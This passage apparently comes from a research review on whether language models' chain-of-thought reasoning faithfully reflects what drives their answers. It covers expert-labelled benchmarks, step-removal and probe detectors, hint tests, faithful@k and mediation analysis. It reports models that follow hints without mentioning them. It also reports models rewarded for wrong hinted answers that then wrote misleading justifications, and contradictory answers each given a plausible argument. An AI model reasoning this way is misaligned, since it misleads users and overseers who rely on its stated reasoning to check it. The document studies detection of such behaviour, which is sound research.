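*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses chains that models wrote themselves. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts couldn't see how a model had reached its answer, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as contradictions, one-sided explanations and, most commonly, skipped steps.

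Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But they reached it after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't settle. Kappa also measures only how consistently they came to apply the criteria, not whether the criteria detect unfaithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement applies directly to these labels. An expert could easily mistake an accurate record of muddled reasoning for an unfaithful one.

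Of the 11 detection methods that Shen and colleagues compared, language models acting as judges usually matched the experts' labels best. The comparison used F1, which is high only if a method catches most of the unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms. On logic questions answered by Llama, a judge that assessed the whole chain scored 77.7, while early answering scored 48.6, adding mistakes 47.9 and random guessing 35.4. The judges' advantage is unsurprising, since they and the experts both read the text to assess it. On Gemini's biology answers, however, removing steps scored 66.7 and the same judge 42.5.

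### A metric that points the wrong way

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) analysed the benchmark's labels separately for correct and incorrect answers. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, with guessing giving 0.5.

The benchmark's step-removal metric is the average change in the answer's probability when each step is deleted in turn. A larger average is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning.

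| Detector | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Language model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |

On correct answers, step removal usually rated the chains that experts called post-hoc as more faithful than the ones they called faithful. On incorrect answers, step removal did no better than guessing, and none of the other algorithmic signals the team tested was detectably better than guessing, although their margins of error allow for a small effect.

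Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer again without a missing step if it has solved the problem, but not if it has written a justification for a fixed answer. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the answer probability by an average of 0.230 in faithful chains and 0.405 in post-hoc ones. Ability may therefore distort comparisons between single chains, much as it distorted Lanham and colleagues' comparisons between models.

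Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of examples, which didn't rely on expert labels. The genuine chains came from problems that a model had solved unaided. The others came from problems that it got wrong until the prompt suggested the correct answer, which it then gave without mentioning the suggestion. Step removal scored 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the genuine group contains only problems the model can already solve, so one would expect low sensitivity to missing steps there. They accept that the result supports their explanation more than it provides independent evidence against the metric.

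The expert labels have also changed. The original paper counted 185 correct answers with unfaithful reasoning among 1,183 chains, but the later release that Angdembay and colleagues used had only 107 among 1,303, so the share of unfaithful chains with incorrect answers rose from 52% to 69%. The benchmark's documentation also had the codes for correct and incorrect answers swapped until its maintainers fixed the error in July 2026.

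The experts may have known which answers were wrong when they labelled the reasoning. That could help explain why an incorrect answer predicts an "unfaithful" label so well.

### Artificial rationalisations

Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion by telling a model the correct answer and asking it to write a justification. Angdembay and colleagues did this with seven models, and in all seven, probes trained on the model's internal states could distinguish these justifications from genuine solutions. But the Llama probe averaged 0.431 on the expert-labelled chains with incorrect answers, no better than guessing.

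Probes trained on Llama's unmentioned hints did somewhat better on the same chains, averaging 0.616. The equivalent probes for Qwen did better only when trained on logic questions instead of mathematics.

These results add to the doubts about the validation by Manqing Liu's team, whose post-hoc model also had the correct answer in its prompt.

Detectors that use a model's internal states may still do better than ones that alter or read its text. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes VERITAS, which tracks how information develops inside the model. Its balanced accuracy was 0.743, against 0.610 for methods based on the model's output probabilities, 0.533 for text-level signals and 0.5 for guessing. The evaluation included FaithCoT-Bench, so the result depends partly on the same expert labels.

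### Hints that models leave out

Hint tests don't need an expert to judge whether reasoning looks faithful. The experimenter adds a hint and, if the answer changes, checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, which Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Some prompts said that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system containing the answer. For the group of hints that included these, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

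Chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude with an outcome reward on hard mathematics and coding problems initially raised the rate at which it mentioned the hint, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, about which of four things increases cancer risk, the hint points to fish, and the model argues for fish at length without mentioning the hint.

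*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also by Zaman and Srivastava, disputes the conclusion that reasoning is unfaithful if it omits a hint the model used. They argue that a model's computation is spread across many internal parts, so any written account has to compress it and leave things out. An omitted hint may therefore be a sign that the account is incomplete rather than unfaithful. They call an account incomplete if it leaves out an influence, which is a broader use of the term than Jia and colleagues' definition of completeness.

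In experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint did not mention it. But many of these chains passed other faithfulness tests. In many settings, more than 20% passed the filler-token test, and the figure reached 60% for one small model and 72% in later tests of larger models. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B chains that omitted the hint and could be tested by unlearning passed that test.

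Passing the filler-token test shows that the text affected the answer, but an invented argument for the hinted answer can also affect it. The unlearning result is also weaker than it looks, because a chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If unlearning a step changed the answer 7% of the time merely by disturbing the model, a ten-step chain would pass about half the time.

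### Looking for one honest attempt

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention a hint if it had more chances. They sampled 128 attempts per question and kept the n attempts that gave the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The published score averages this over questions.

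When the hint came from a professor, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness, since a truly unfaithful model would not start mentioning the hint after more attempts.

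A model can score high even if it rarely mentions the hint. Suppose 40 attempts follow the hint and only 4 of them mention it. Faithful@1 is 0.10, but faithful@16 is 0.88. A user, who normally reads a single chain, still has a 90% chance of reading one that omits the hint.

The researchers give two replies to the objection that the metric picks out a few favourable attempts, but neither answers it. The first is that the score rises steadily with k. The formula never falls as k increases, and it rises whenever some attempts mention the hint and others don't. The second is that the score rises for professor hints but stays nearly flat for the others. Different base rates could produce that difference. If one attempt in 1,000 mentioned a metadata hint, the chance of finding a mention in 16 attempts would still be under 2%.

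Faithful@k could still be useful for auditing, because sampling a model repeatedly may reveal an influence that a single chain omits. But the auditor needs a reliable way to recognise mentions of the hint, and the judge model in this study was poor at this. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned it. Missed mentions make models look less faithful, while the chance of at least one false mention rises with k. If a judge wrongly marked 5% of chains as mentioning the hint, a model that never mentioned it would score about 0.56 with 16 attempts.

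Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's wording and reached the same conclusions. This check doesn't correct the faithful@k scores.

Young (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 chains from 12 open models and argues that the mention rate isn't an objective property of a model. Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of FaithMATE because the results depend on how researchers identify a mention.

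### Influence through the reasoning

The best evidence that unmentioned hints can affect the answer through the written reasoning comes from mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct and indirect effects. Suppose the prompt for the pen problem includes a professor's hint that the answer is 72. With no hint in the prompt and reasoning written without it, the probability that the model answers 72 is 0.02. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.28. Leaving the hint out of the prompt but using the reasoning the model wrote with it gives 0.60, so the indirect effect is 0.58.

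For professor hints, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, while the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. In Qwen-3-32B, reasoning written under metadata hints made the hinted answer less probable.

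The indirect effect shows that the reasoning affects the model's answer, rather than being added after the model has settled on one. But an invented argument for 72 could also have a large indirect effect, and a reader would still not know about the hint.

The incompleteness argument is strongest when the reasoning describes real considerations and leaves out one influence among several. It is weaker for the Anthropic models that wrote false arguments for rewarded answers, because those arguments omitted the hint and also added misleading reasons. Zaman and Srivastava consider the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, but object to treating it as a measure of faithfulness as a whole. They don't claim that all reasoning is faithful. A model can also mention a hint that didn't affect its answer, so mentioning a hint doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

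Anthropic acknowledges that its tests were contrived and that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to reveal what it was relying on.

Misleading reasoning also appears without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "Yes" to both and wrote a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one answer must be wrong, but a reader who saw only one argument might have no reason to doubt it.
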